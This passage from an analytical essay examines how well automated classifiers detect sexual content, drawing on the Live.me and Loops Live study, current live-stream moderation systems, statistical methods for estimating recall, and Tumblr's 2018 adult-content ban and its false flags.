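| Consumers | 30,872 | 2,970 (9.6%) | 1,243 | 1 (0.08%) |
| Normal | 2,904,400 | 136,266 (4.7%) | 271,842 | 24 (0.009%) |

Loops Live had banned all but three of its 92 producers, but Live.me had taken no action against 4,026 of its 7,135. Lykousas and colleagues considered whether broadcasters might have fooled OpenNSFW with adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to make a classifier go wrong, but thought this unlikely. They concluded that Live.me's moderation was "highly ineffective" at detecting producers of adult content. They took the Loops Live result as support for the classifier, since its labels almost entirely matched the moderators' decisions.

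Producers made up 78 percent of the accounts that Loops Live had banned, but only about 2 percent of those that Live.me had banned. The researchers took the many banned "normal" accounts as evidence that many people were breaking other rules. Live.me banned people readily but, judging by the classifier's scores, mostly for something other than sexual content.

Lykousas and colleagues blamed Live.me's failure partly on its reliance on user reports. Viewers who sought out sexual broadcasts had no reason to report them, so the broadcasters carried on. The researchers recommended that live-streaming services add real-time automatic detection. They also suggested suspending viewers who deliberately look for sexual content, even though watching it broke neither app's rules, because they expected lower demand to reduce supply.

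Consumers linked producers who otherwise had little connection to one another. They followed far more accounts than other users did, and on Live.me they had the fewest followers of the three groups. About 88 percent of Live.me's consumers had never received a gift, compared with 21 percent of its producers. Live.me's consumers were closely connected to each other, with about 270 times as many follow links among them as in a comparison network that kept each account's number of links but rewired them at random. For producers the ratio was about four. The researchers also ran HITS, an algorithm that ranks accounts as hubs if they follow important accounts and as authorities if important hubs follow them. Consumers were the strongest hubs on both apps. On Live.me nearly all the strongest authorities were producers, and the proportion of banned accounts rose with the authority score. Neither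 app let users repost a broadcast, and Lykousas and colleagues speculate that some consumers watched the public list for sexual streams and passed the links to others. The researchers concluded that the easiest way to find such streams was through the consumers.

### Why they used a pre-trained model, and how they protected users

The researchers used OpenNSFW partly because of the scale of the data. The Live.me sample alone held nearly three million accounts, and a classifier could score their replays without anyone watching them. Yahoo had already trained OpenNSFW, so the researchers didn't have to collect and label pornography first.

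They also wanted to avoid exposing people to offensive material, so they did not pay online crowd workers to sort the broadcasts into categories, as other researchers had done. The earlier study of Tumblr and Flickr had relied on people reading descriptive data about accounts without examining the images. Lykousas and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for live video, where the offensive content is in the picture and the username may be ordinary.

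The researchers acknowledged that their results depended on the accuracy of an automatic classifier. They considered this acceptable because OpenNSFW is a convolutional network, and such networks were the leading method for image classification and matched people on many tasks. They expected that using a better model, instead of OpenNSFW or alongside it, would improve the results.

Both apps' terms of service made users' data and activity public by default, but the researchers still limited how they used it, following the approach of Michael Zimmer, a scholar of research ethics who had written about academic use of Facebook data. They replaced every user's ID with a random identifier, kept the data anonymous throughout the analysis and published only aggregate results about groups of accounts. They also put the datasets online for others to use.

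### How services check live video now

Lykousas and colleagues scored broadcasts that had already ended, but a service that wants to stop a sexual broadcast has to decide while people are watching. Many services still start by taking stills from the video and scoring them. *Real Time Threats* (Gorwa and Thakur, 2024), a study of child protection on live-streaming services for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a typical commercial tool. It runs consecutive frames from a stream through several classifiers, each of which returns a score for one kind of harm. The platform that buys the tool decides what to do at which score.

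Alibaba Cloud's *High-frequency content moderation* gives instructions for one such service, in which the customer can set the interval between stills at anything from 5 seconds to an hour. Alibaba recommends frequent stills for dating apps and top broadcasters. For video games and events, it recommends a cheaper method that uses the complete images that video compression stores at intervals. At the shortest interval the software checks 720 images an hour, compared with 1,200 in the Live.me study. At the longest it checks one, and would miss almost anything brief. When the software finds pornography, it saves the image and notifies the customer with a label, a confidence rate and a suggested action. In the sample notification, the suggested action is "review" even though the confidence rate is 100.

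Platforms have a more reliable tool for illegal images that someone has already identified. They store a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each one and compare new uploads against the list. This rarely helps with live video, most of which nobody has seen before. In a letter to US senators, Twitch (2024) explained that even rebroadcasting an old recording changes the pixels enough to defeat the comparison. Twitch therefore scans live streams for possible nudity and has staff review what its models and users flag. In the second half of 2023, staff reviewed 95 percent of these reports within an hour, though a short broadcast can end before then.

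The largest services also analyse sound and text. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (2025) describes a TikTok system that cuts each stream into 20-second clips and examines the frames, the audio and the transcribed speech. A classifier trained on known kinds of violation takes about 0.4 seconds per clip. A second part takes about four seconds and compares the clip with past violations, to catch material that fits none of the classifier's categories. At the threshold TikTok set for automatic action, the classifier has 90 percent precision and finds 47 percent of violations. Human moderators check the less certain detections, and broadcasters can appeal. Most of the paper's examples of violations are pirated sport, films and television, so the 47 percent figure is weak evidence of how much nudity the classifier finds.

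In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a newer TikTok model, now used for both video and live streams, detects sexual content. The test set had about 45,500 items, each labelled by at least three people, and 12 percent broke the sexual-content rules. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.12 on this set. A version given a transcript of the speech scored 0.447. When the engineers gave the model the sound itself and retrained all of it, the score rose to 0.554. Tone of voice and background noise probably carry evidence that a transcript loses, although Ye and colleagues caution that their test can't separate this from transcription errors. Even the better version is far from being able to find most sexual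 broadcasts with few false alarms.

Some checks apply to the account rather than the content of its stream. TikTok doesn't let anyone under 18 host a live stream, and YouTube at one time required 50 subscribers before an account could go live. One industry expert told Gorwa and Thakur that companies first analysed video, then moved to audio and transcripts, and now increasingly look for suspicious account behaviour. In the Live.me study, Lykousas and colleagues had already planned to develop detection based on who follows whom.

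TikTok's practice also shows how the decision to act has moved from people to software. In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, TikTok says its systems remove content automatically when they are highly confident and the violation is clear-cut, such as nudity. Less certain cases go to moderators. This description covers all of TikTok, not only its live streams. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), automated systems made 97.4 percent of TikTok's video removals worldwide in the second quarter of 2026.

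Moderation mistakes affect many broadcasters. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok suspended more than 42.8 million live sessions and restored over 3.75 million, or about one in eleven, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025*. These figures cover all of TikTok's rules, and they don't show how many sessions were wrongly suspended and never restored, or how many violations were missed. Gorwa and Thakur looked for figures that would let outsiders compare the accuracy of different companies' systems for protecting children on live streams, and found none.

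## How far the Live.me and Loops Live results can be trusted

Lykousas and colleagues called Live.me's moderation ineffective because 4,026 of the 7,135 accounts they had labelled as producers of adult content were still active. That conclusion holds only if those accounts broke the app's rules on sexual content and the moderators overlooked them. The researchers checked their labels by comparing them with the companies' bans and by looking at frames from 150 flagged accounts.

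### Bans as ground truth

A ban is a poor label for sexual content, especially on Live.me. Only 3,109 (2.2 percent) of the 142,345 banned accounts in the sample scored above the threshold. The rest had broken other rules, had broadcast sexual content that OpenNSFW scored too low, or had left no replays for the crawler to collect. Lykousas and colleagues list the lack of data on why accounts were banned among their limitations. To compensate, they judged each account by its replays.

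Live.me's later statements show that it banned accounts for many reasons. LiveMe (2018) announced that it had banned 42,000 accounts since July of that year, for behaviour ranging from cyberbullying and harassment to online grooming. After a television investigation in May 2018, the company removed 600,000 accounts. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Live streaming app 'LiveMe' makes major changes following award-winning FOX 11 investigation*, these included anyone under 18, anyone "suspicious" and anyone who might be unwelcome. The researchers had finished collecting data before either round of bans, but the reasons for the 2017 bans were probably just as varied.

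The bans still affected the results, because the researchers set the Live.me threshold at 0.82, the score that best separated banned from unbanned accounts. Whether a user was classed as a "producer" or as "normal" therefore depended partly on how often Live.me banned bullies and people who rebroadcast football. If it had banned fewer of them, a larger share of its banned accounts would have had high scores, and the same method could have produced a lower threshold.

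On Loops Live, this way of choosing the threshold inflated the agreement between the labels and the bans. The procedure searched for the score above which banned accounts stood out and settled on 0.93, so a high ban rate above that score is unsurprising. Loops Live had banned 89 of the 92 accounts above it (96.7 percent). Part of the agreement is real, because Loops Live had banned only 0.04 percent of the accounts in the sample, and no threshold would have picked out such a group if the scores had been unrelated to the bans. A fairer test would set the threshold on half of the accounts and measure the agreement on the other half.

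The seed accounts also raise the agreement slightly, because the researchers picked only banned accounts as seeds. Excluding them changes the share of banned producers only a little, to 95 percent on Loops Live (56 of 59) and 42 percent on Live.me (2,881 of 6,907).

The high Loops Live threshold matters more. About 0.4 percent of all accounts in the study scored above 0.5. If that share holds for Loops Live alone, roughly 1,000 of its accounts scored between 0.5 and 0.93, and the company had banned at most 25 of them. If a tenth of those accounts had broadcast sexual content, Loops Live would have banned at most 114 of 192 offenders, or 59 percent, and its moderation would look much more like Live.me's.

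Lykousas and colleagues interpreted the bans differently on the two apps. On Loops Live they counted the match between labels and bans in favour of the classifier, but on Live.me they blamed the mismatch on the moderators. A classifier that made many mistakes on Live.me would have produced the same mismatch, so we cannot tell from the bans alone whether the classifier or the moderators were wrong. The hand check is therefore the main evidence for the labels.

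### The hand check

The researchers checked frames from 100 randomly chosen Live.me producers and 50 randomly chosen Loops Live producers. All 150 had shown nudity or semi-nudity.

The 3/*n* rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that at least 97 percent of the Live.me producers had shown nudity or semi-nudity. If 3 percent had shown neither, the chance of drawing 100 accounts without finding one of them would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. The same calculation gives 94 percent for the 50 Loops Live accounts, but these were more than half of all 92 producers, and allowing for that raises the bound to about 97 percent.

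At most about 210 of the 7,135 Live.me producers showed no nudity or semi-nudity. Even if all 210 were among the active accounts, about 3,800 active accounts had shown one or the other at least once. This is good evidence that OpenNSFW was not simply wrongly flagging lamps and sofas, as PicBlock had on Chatroulette.

Semi-nudity may not break the rule, though. A shirtless man and a woman in a bikini are both semi-nude, but the rules that Lykousas and colleagues describe prohibited sex-related content that promoted sexual activity, exploitation or assault, and neither picture necessarily does that. The app's later written rules were stricter. Internet Matters' *What is LiveMe?* reports a ban on sexual images and nudity, and the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *LiveMe* quotes a ban on "sexually suggestive behaviours". But the Australian guide also says that most of the app's streams appear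 to be sexually suggestive, so the moderators evidently tolerated much that the written rules excluded.

Lykousas and colleagues did not report how many of the 100 Live.me accounts had shown nudity and how many only semi-nudity, and the split could change their conclusion. If half of the 7,135 producers had shown nothing beyond semi-nudity and Live.me had left all of those alone, it would have banned 3,109 of the remaining 3,568, or 87 percent. The reported figure of 43.5 percent measures how often Live.me banned accounts that OpenNSFW scored highly, not how often it banned accounts that broke its rules.

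The check also had no comparison group. The researchers knew that OpenNSFW had flagged every account they opened, and a person who expects nudity may count a borderline frame that they would otherwise not count. Mixing in unflagged accounts, without telling the viewer which were which, would have removed this bias.

Checking unflagged accounts as well would have provided some information about recall. Checking only flagged accounts can reveal false positives but not false negatives. A classifier that flagged one obviously pornographic account and missed 10,000 others would pass such a check.

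The seed accounts give weak evidence of how much the classifier missed. Of the 390 seeds on Live.me, 162 fell below the threshold. If every seed had broadcast sexual content, recall would be 58 percent, and the same calculation gives 70 percent for Loops Live. Some seeds had surely lost their accounts for other reasons, which would make the true figures higher. Missing replays cannot explain the 162, because the researchers gave accounts without replays a score of 0 and every Live.me seed scored at least 0.5. Each of the 162 therefore had a frame that scored between 0.5 and 0.82. On Loops Live, the 14 unflagged seeds scored between roughly 0.8 and 0.93, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught them.

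### Why flagged accounts might have stayed active

Lykousas and colleagues attributed the 4,026 active producers to a shortage of reports, because viewers who enjoyed the broadcasts had no reason to complain. They could not test this because they did not have the app's reports. The most serious alternative explanation is that semi-nudity was tolerated.

The researchers may have missed some punishments because they recorded only whether an account was active or shut at each crawl, about once a week. Live.me used both temporary suspensions and permanent bans. YouNow, a similar live-streaming app, also allows both, according to its *Banning and Suspension*. A suspension that began and ended between crawls would not appear in the data. Moderators may also have stopped a broadcast, or deleted a replay after the crawler had copied it, without closing the account.

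Delays in moderation could account for a few more cases. Someone who first undressed on camera in November 2017 received a high score at once, but the moderators may have needed another week to act. The researchers could have measured this delay by looking up the 4,026 accounts again months later.

Finally, Live.me may have used its own classifier, which may have disagreed with OpenNSFW. In a statement carried by KFI AM 640's *Pedophiles Using App to Manipulate Underage Girls into Sexual Acts* (2018), Live.me said that it relied heavily on artificial intelligence and 100 moderators. If Live.me's model gave a stream a low score, moderators might never have seen it, and the study would then have partly compared one classifier with another.

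Outside evidence supports the view that sexual content was getting past Live.me's moderation. A FOX 11 television investigation in May 2018, summarised by KFI AM 640, found adults using virtual gifts to push girls into sexual acts on the app. It shows that the failure was serious, but not how common it was. Lykousas and colleagues put the app's minimum age at 18 in 2017, but FOX 5 Atlanta reports that the company raised it from 13 to 18 only after the investigation.

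Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, returned to the app and studied the chat messages in 291,487 live broadcasts by accounts from the first study. They sorted 64,104 of these broadcasts by the words that viewers and broadcasters used. In the largest group, 19 percent, most of the chat was requests to show something or take clothes off. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on how OpenNSFW scored any particular broadcast. However, the researchers had no comparison group of accounts that the first study had labelled "normal", so it is unclear whether 19 percent is unusual for the app.

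The collection probably also includes broadcasts by consumers, whom the researchers had labelled only because of the accounts they followed. Lykousas and Patsakis describe all the broadcasters as labelled producers, yet they count 38,099 of them in English-speaking countries, more than five times the 7,135 producers of the first study. The larger number is exactly the sum of Live.me's producers, Live.me's consumers and Loops Live's 92 producers in 2017.

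The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lykousas and colleagues made. Several thousand Live.me accounts had shown nudity or semi-nudity and were still active, and at least some sexual broadcasters had escaped the moderators. Nobody knows what share of the real offenders Live.me had caught. Checking 200 of the active accounts against the written rule would have helped greatly to estimate it.

### When one frame decides

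Scoring each account by its most suspicious frame, the opposite of SafeVchat's rule, has a cost that grows with the length of the video. If each harmless frame has a chance *q* of scoring above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless broadcast of *N* frames gets a flag is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With *q* at 0.1 percent and the 1,200 frames of an hour-long replay, this gives the 70 percent in the earlier example. The 0.1 percent rate is only an illustration, and audits since 2024 have measured real rates for several ready-made classifiers. The broadcasts that Lykousas and Patsakis collected averaged 31.4 minutes, or about 630 sampled frames, which gives 47 percent. Ten such broadcasts from the same person would raise the probability above 99 percent.

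The true figures are lower because neighbouring frames look alike. If the hour contains only 50 distinct scenes, and the classifier makes one independent decision about each, the chance of a false flag falls to 5 percent. The chance for a given app is somewhere between 5 and 70 percent, or even lower, depending on how people use their cameras.

Errors can cluster strongly, as a test from a neighbouring field shows. *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (2026) reports running a detector for edited video on 100 unedited videos. The detector wrongly flagged 865 of 37,423 frames, or 2.3 percent. If those errors had been independent, practically every video would have contained at least one, but all 865 fell in five videos. In one of them, a sudden change of light or a jerk of the camera had triggered the detector. Errors in nudity detection may cluster less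 or more than this, but they surely cluster too.

Accumulated errors did limited damage in the Live.me study. According to the hand check, the program wrongly flagged at most about 210 of all the producers it scored who showed no nudity or semi-nudity. OpenNSFW must therefore have made very few errors above 0.82, or made them in long runs. An operator who copied the method with a threshold of 0.5 could not count on the same result.

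Using the maximum also treats frequent and occasional broadcasters differently, because each new replay can raise an account's score but never lower it. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on detecting computer-generated video, proves that when one hit is enough for a flag, longer viewing can only raise recall and the false-positive rate together. It proposes choosing a single threshold from the highest scores that complete harmless videos reach, so that the permitted error rate already includes every chance of a false alarm along the way. Tuning a separate threshold for each moment fails because each further look adds another chance of error. For accounts, this means setting the threshold using data from people with similar amounts of video.

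Lykousas and colleagues found that producers had received more likes and gifts than the other groups, and treated this as a trait of people who broadcast adult content. Part of the difference follows from how the groups were defined, since only people who broadcast could become producers, while the "normal" group included many who never did. People who broadcast daily also receive more gifts and have more chances of a single high-scoring frame.

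Brief exposures cause the opposite error. With one still every three seconds, a one-second exposure lands in a sampled frame one time in three, and a two-second exposure two times in three. Checking more of the video takes more computation. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) describes a test in which a model checked computer-generated video in short chunks as it appeared. When the model examined every chunk, no unsafe frame got out in 92.2 percent of streams. When it examined only selected chunks, the figure fell to 87.7 percent, but it scored 31 frames instead of 55.

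### Averages, votes and runs of frames

Researchers have tried other ways of turning frame scores into one decision about a video. *YouTube-8M* (2016), which presents a large collection of labelled videos, averages the scores of all frames to reduce the effect of outliers and capture a video's main themes. That suits questions such as whether a video is about cooking. In *Applying deep learning to classify pornographic images and videos* (2015), each frame casts a vote and the majority decides. This works for a collection of pornographic films, in which most frames are explicit, but it misses half a minute of nudity in an hour of chat. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) makes the same objection, arguing that a few pornographic frames should be enough to mark the whole video.

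An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In one hour-long broadcast, a person is naked for 30 seconds, which covers 10 sampled frames. In another, the classifier misreads a single harmless frame. The frames showing nudity score 0.95, the misread frame scores 0.90 and ordinary frames score 0.05.

| Rule | 30 seconds of nudity | One misread frame |
|---|---|---|
| Highest frame | 0.95 | 0.90 |
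| Average of all 1,200 frames | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Majority vote | 10 of 1,200 votes | 1 of 1,200 votes |
| Highest average of 8 frames in a row | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Three frames in a row above 0.82 | flag | no flag |

At a threshold of 0.82, the highest-frame rule flags both broadcasts, while the average and the vote clear both. Only the last two rules tell the broadcasts apart, but they can miss short exposures. With one frame sampled every three seconds, a rule that requires three high scores in a row can never catch an exposure shorter than six seconds, and only exposures of at least nine seconds are certain to span three frames. Neither rule helps when a bad camera angle lasts half a minute, because neither can distinguish a run of wrong scores from a run of right ones.

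*Selecting Relevant Web Trained Concepts for Automated Event Retrieval* (2015) proposes a compromise that cuts the video into parts, averages the highest score from each part, and repeats this with larger and smaller parts. This gives higher scores to events that recur throughout the video. It would work less well for a single episode of nudity, because most parts would still have low scores.

The choice of rule also determines what testers must count. A test on separate images can't measure the error rate per broadcast, so testers need many whole harmless broadcasts. In the test of computer-generated video, the system interrupted 1 of 225 harmless streams, or 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 2.47 percent. On a platform with a million broadcasts, 0.25 percent of them sexual, and 90 percent recall, that interval would mean anywhere from about 800 false flags and 74 percent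 precision to almost 25,000 false flags and 8 percent precision.

### Sampling the accounts that were not flagged

Measuring recall requires checking the accounts that the classifier passed for sexual content. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, worked out how to do this for document searches in lawsuits, where lawyers need to know how much a search has missed. The same method applies directly to accounts. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged accounts and another of the unflagged accounts, then scale the number found to contain sexual content in each sample up to the size of its group.

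Suppose a classifier has flagged 7,000 accounts and passed 2.9 million, roughly the proportions on Live.me. Labellers find that 98 percent of a sample of the flagged accounts really break the rule, which makes 6,860 correct flags. They then look at 3,000 unflagged accounts and find 3 that break it. That is 0.1 percent, or about 2,900 accounts in the whole pile. The estimate is:

recall = 6,860 / (6,860 + 2,900) = 70 percent

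Three finds are so few that chance could easily have produced one or seven instead. The 95 percent interval for the number of missed accounts runs from about 600 to 8,500, so recall could be anywhere from 45 to 92 percent. That range is wide, but the hand check of 150 flagged accounts could provide far less information about recall.

A smaller sample would be misleading as well as imprecise. If the labellers had looked at only 100 unflagged accounts, they would probably have found no violations and estimated recall at 100 percent. Yet up to 3 percent of the unflagged accounts could still break the rule, which would mean 87,000 missed accounts and a recall of 7 percent. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to take small samples, as long as they report only the estimate. In one of his examples, the true recall is 25 percent, but estimates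 based on samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged documents average 31 percent. About one time in twenty, the evaluator finds nothing in the unflagged sample and reports perfect recall. Publishing the interval along with the estimate would fix this problem.

Narrowing the interval with a plain random sample takes many labels, about 96,000 to estimate a miss rate of 0.1 percent to within a fifth of its value. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a method that needs fewer. They ran a simple filter on 1.7 million comments, 5.9 percent of them toxic, and removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter was right about nearly 95 percent of the comments but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones. To estimate the share of toxic comments caught, they used a second classifier to sort the comments the filter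 had not removed into groups by score. They labelled a few from each group, then used most of the remaining labels on the groups where toxic and harmless comments were mixed. The best version needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample. A poor sorting classifier saves less work but does not bias the estimate, because people make every final judgement.

On Live.me, the obvious group to sample heavily would have been the roughly 4,600 accounts that scored between 0.5 and 0.82, where the 162 unflagged seeds were. The researchers would also have had to exclude accounts without replays, since they had no video to label. This would have reduced the number of unflagged accounts, perhaps by a lot, so a miss rate of 0.1 percent would have meant fewer missed accounts. The resulting recall would have covered only people whose replays were still available at the next crawl.

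When violations are rare, labelling mistakes can make up much of the count. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless items, about half of the reported violations are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest deals with this. Every day the company draws a random sample of the content its users saw, weighted towards popular and risky items, and corrects for the weighting afterwards. A multimodal model labels the sample, and people check part of its work.

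In the invented example, a labeller with that error rate would be expected to mark 3 harmless accounts in 3,000, which is as many as the sample turned up. Dobi and colleagues correct for such errors with a standard formula. Here *f* is the labeller's false-positive rate and *r* its recall:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If *f* is 0.05 percent and *r* is 95 percent, the measured 0.1 percent becomes 0.053 percent. The number of missed accounts falls from 2,900 to about 1,500, and the estimated recall rises from 70 to 82 percent. With so few finds, it is simpler to have two more people look at each one.

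Lykousas and colleagues avoided large-scale human labelling partly to spare people from offensive material. But sampling the unflagged accounts would have exposed labellers to very little of it. In the example, they check 3,000 accounts and find three that break the rule.

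## Tumblr, 2018: a classifier used to enforce a ban

Lykousas and colleagues ran their classifier from outside the apps, so a wrong score had no effect on broadcasters. In December 2018, Tumblr ran a classifier on its own users' posts and hid what it flagged. Tumblr is a blogging site where people publish and repost pictures, GIFs, videos and text. It had long allowed pornography. Pilipets and Paasonen (2020), in *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, explain that users could post sexual images if they tagged them, and that a default "safe" mode made such posts easy to avoid.

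In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store because of child pornography on the site, according to *Tumblr bans porn to clean up the blogging platform* (2018). On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on adult content that would take effect on 17 December and cover everything users had posted since the site opened in 2007.

In the announcement, Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, wrote that more people would feel comfortable on the site without adult content. He treated child abuse images as a separate matter because Tumblr had never allowed them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, suspected other motives. Its *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* lists the loss of the app, a ban on Tumblr in Indonesia, and SESTA/FOSTA, a pair of US bills that made platforms liable for some of what their users post about prostitution. Tumblr never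 confirmed that any of these was a reason for the ban.

### The rule and the detector

The ban covered photos and videos of real people's genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and sex acts in any visual form, including drawings. Fortune (2018) reports that Tumblr still allowed written erotica, and nudity in sculpture and illustrations that didn't show sex acts. Breastfeeding and nipples in medical or political pictures were also exempt.

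A developer can train a network to find nipples, but the picture alone often doesn't show whether they belong to a patient, a protester or a performer. D'Onofrio acknowledged that it was "not simple at scale" to separate pornography from a nude protest or the statue of David. He wrote that Tumblr would rely on automated tools to identify adult content and on people to train the tools and keep them in check, and he warned users to expect mistakes.

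Tumblr enforced the ban with algorithms that were originally part of Safe Mode, the setting that filtered sensitive posts, according to The Verge's *Tumblr is already flagging innocent posts as porn* (2018). A false positive in Safe Mode hid a post only from people who had the filter on, but under the ban it hid the post from everyone except its owner. Tumblr had reason to expect such errors, because it had already apologised for Safe Mode filtering out LGBTQ+ posts that were not explicit.

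Flagged posts stayed on Tumblr's servers. PhoneArena's *Tumblr announces "adult content" ban that starts in two weeks* reports that the company moved them to a page only the owner could see. Each flagged image had an appeal button, which worked on the website and in recent versions of the Android app. Blogs that Tumblr had already marked "explicit" could continue with permitted content, but the company reset their profile pictures and headers to the defaults.

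### The flagged posts

The flags appeared within hours of the announcement, and users began posting screenshots of the odd ones. The Verge's examples include a vase, photos of tights, a drawing of a witch floating among kelp, and illustrations of people running and swimming. The user who reported the vase and the tights said that photos of dildos had not been flagged. The title of Vice's *Tumblr's Algorithm Thinks Vomiting Unicorns, Raw Chicken, and Boot Cleaners Are Porn* lists three more. Pilipets and Paasonen mention fully clothed selfies, whales, dolphins and the cartoon cat Garfield, and PiunikaWeb's *Tumblr's censoring algorithm even flagged this photo as adult content* (2019) mentions photos of cats and dogs. Several users told Griffin (2018), in *Tumblr ban on pornography ban flags vast number of posts across site*, that Tumblr had flagged its own posts. The most widely shared image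 in Pilipets and Paasonen's collection was a screenshot showing that D'Onofrio's announcement had been flagged.

Sarah Burstein, a law professor, ran a Tumblr blog about new design patents, which are mostly black-and-white line drawings of products. According to the EFF, her flagged posts included a heart-shaped necklace, a tyre, a coat hanger, a pair of LED jeans, troll socks and an inflatable flamingo.

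When the ban took effect on 17 December, Tumblr published a clarification that included a GIF showing four examples of permitted nudity. Gizmodo's *Tumblr's Porn Filter Flags Its Own Examples of 'Permitted' Nudity* reports that Tumblr hid the GIF at once when a reporter posted it from an ordinary account. When the reporter uploaded the four pictures separately, Tumblr hid two, which appeared to show a breast ultrasound and a pro-choice protest. A rule that judges a GIF by its highest-scoring frame would produce this pattern, but Tumblr has not disclosed how it scored moving images.

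### What the examples can and cannot show

The screenshots show mistakes the detector made, but not how often it made them, because people share a flagged vase and don't mention the thousands that weren't flagged. Tumblr published no error rate, and outsiders could not calculate one without knowing how many images the detector had checked.

The archive was also so large that even an excellent detector would have produced plenty of absurd examples. The Week's *Tumblr apologises as 'lazy' porn ban comes into effect* quotes the company's apology, which referred to "tens of billions" of GIFs, videos and photos. Suppose there were 20 billion, that 5 percent of them broke the rule, and that the detector had 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It would correctly flag 900 million items and wrongly flag 19 million. Its precision would be 98 percent, far better than anything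 measured on Chatroulette.

Burstein's flagged posts are better evidence than a stray screenshot because they all come from one blog with one kind of picture. The EFF names at least eleven that were wrongly flagged, and doesn't claim its list is complete. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, eleven wrong flags would be typical of a blog with about 11,000 harmless posts. Unless Burstein's blog was that large, the detector's false-positive rate on line drawings was higher than 0.1 percent.

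Tumblr chose the pictures in Gizmodo's test, so the reporter could not have selected them to produce failures. But two errors in four attempts are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The pictures were also hard cases, since each showed the kind of nudity that the rule made an exception for, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier handled photos of pets or chairs.

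Claims of bias also need a comparison. The actor Wil Wheaton posted pictures of men kissing as an experiment, and Tumblr flagged the post, according to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. Wheaton blamed either a badly designed algorithm or homophobic people. To tell whether it mattered that both people were men, he would have needed to post similar pictures of men kissing women, and enough of both kinds to rule out chance.

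Tumblr itself could have measured the classifier's precision to within about two percentage points by labelling 2,000 randomly chosen flagged posts, which takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Drawing separate samples of photographs, drawings and GIFs would have exposed a problem with line art before anyone lost a post. If Tumblr made such a check, it did not publish the result.

### Explanations for the errors

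The most common explanation is a gap in the training data. An expert whom WIRED consulted suspected that Tumblr had included too few cartoons, which fits Burstein's drawings well. A two-class network like OpenNSFW scores every picture, even if its training included none of that type, and the score may then be close to arbitrary. If most of the drawings in the training set were erotic, the network could learn to associate drawing itself with sexual content.

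Ethan Zuckerman, then director of MIT's Center for Civic Media, told CNN (2019) that developers can find any amount of pornography but few images of people undressing for political reasons. That shortage would explain why the classifier flagged the protest picture in Tumblr's own GIF. It is harder to fix than a shortage of cartoons, which are easy to collect.

Colour may explain some of the other errors. Pilipets and Paasonen note that skin-coloured pictures containing body-like shapes easily cause false positives, which would explain the flagging of raw chicken and mannequins but not of black-and-white patents. A low threshold for flagging images would explain every kind of error. The EFF argues that a company that fears losing customers or being sued has good reason to prefer a filter that catches too much.

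Nobody has confirmed that Tumblr was running OpenNSFW, but some users guessed that it was because Yahoo had released the model in 2016 while it owned Tumblr. The guess is tempting because Yahoo had excluded sketches and cartoons from OpenNSFW's scope. The Daily Dot discusses the model in its coverage of the ban, but WIRED's source said that Tumblr used modified proprietary technology.

WIRED also ran several of the flagged posts through another company's classifier, which rated them safe. So the pictures were not inherently difficult to classify, and a different model or threshold could have got them right. The comparison doesn't show that the second classifier was better overall, because WIRED had picked posts that Tumblr's detector got wrong, and almost any detector with different weaknesses would do well on those. A fair comparison would run both classifiers on the same random sample,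 including pornographic posts.

### Appeals as a check

Tumblr responded to the complaints on 17 December with a clarification. It apologised for "too many wrongfully flagged posts" since the announcement, which it blamed on the difficulty of sorting so much material. It also reworded the guidelines, which it admitted were confusing, and stressed that it was hiding posts, not deleting them. Gizmodo's test that same day showed that the detector still could not handle the exceptions.

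Users' main remedy was to appeal. PiunikaWeb describes a user who appealed a flag on a touching photo and got it back after a manual review. This works well for a single post, because a person can quickly see that a photo of a cat isn't sexual.

It works less well for an archive. In the example above, the detector wrongly flags 19 million posts. If owners appealed one in ten of those flags and each review took 30 seconds, reviewers would need almost 16,000 hours. Finishing in the two weeks before the ban would have taken about 140 people working eight hours every day. A platform that applies a new rule only to new posts receives appeals gradually, and can fix the detector while the queue is still short.

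Many owners of old posts also never appeal. Some have abandoned their blogs and will not see the notice, and others may not bother to appeal over a picture from 2011. Their posts stay hidden even when the error is obvious, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of a low error rate.

Appeals also cannot reveal false negatives, because nobody appeals against a post that stays up. Pilipets and Paasonen found that users' most persistent complaint was about "porn bots", automated accounts that advertise pornographic sites. These accounts got past the filter by posting pictures of attractive but clothed people, or images borrowed from ordinary blogs, and putting the sexual material behind a link. Catching them required account-level checks like those live-streaming companies now use, rather than a better image classifier.

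### The New York settlement

The New York City Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's discrimination law, began investigating in December 2018 after reports that the ban would fall hardest on LGBTQ users. In 2019 Tumblr's owner, Verizon, sold the site to Automattic. Automattic replaced the classifier with one that, according to the 2022 settlement, could "more accurately classify images and data", and had people make the final decision on appeals. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports these changes but gives no figures for the improvement.

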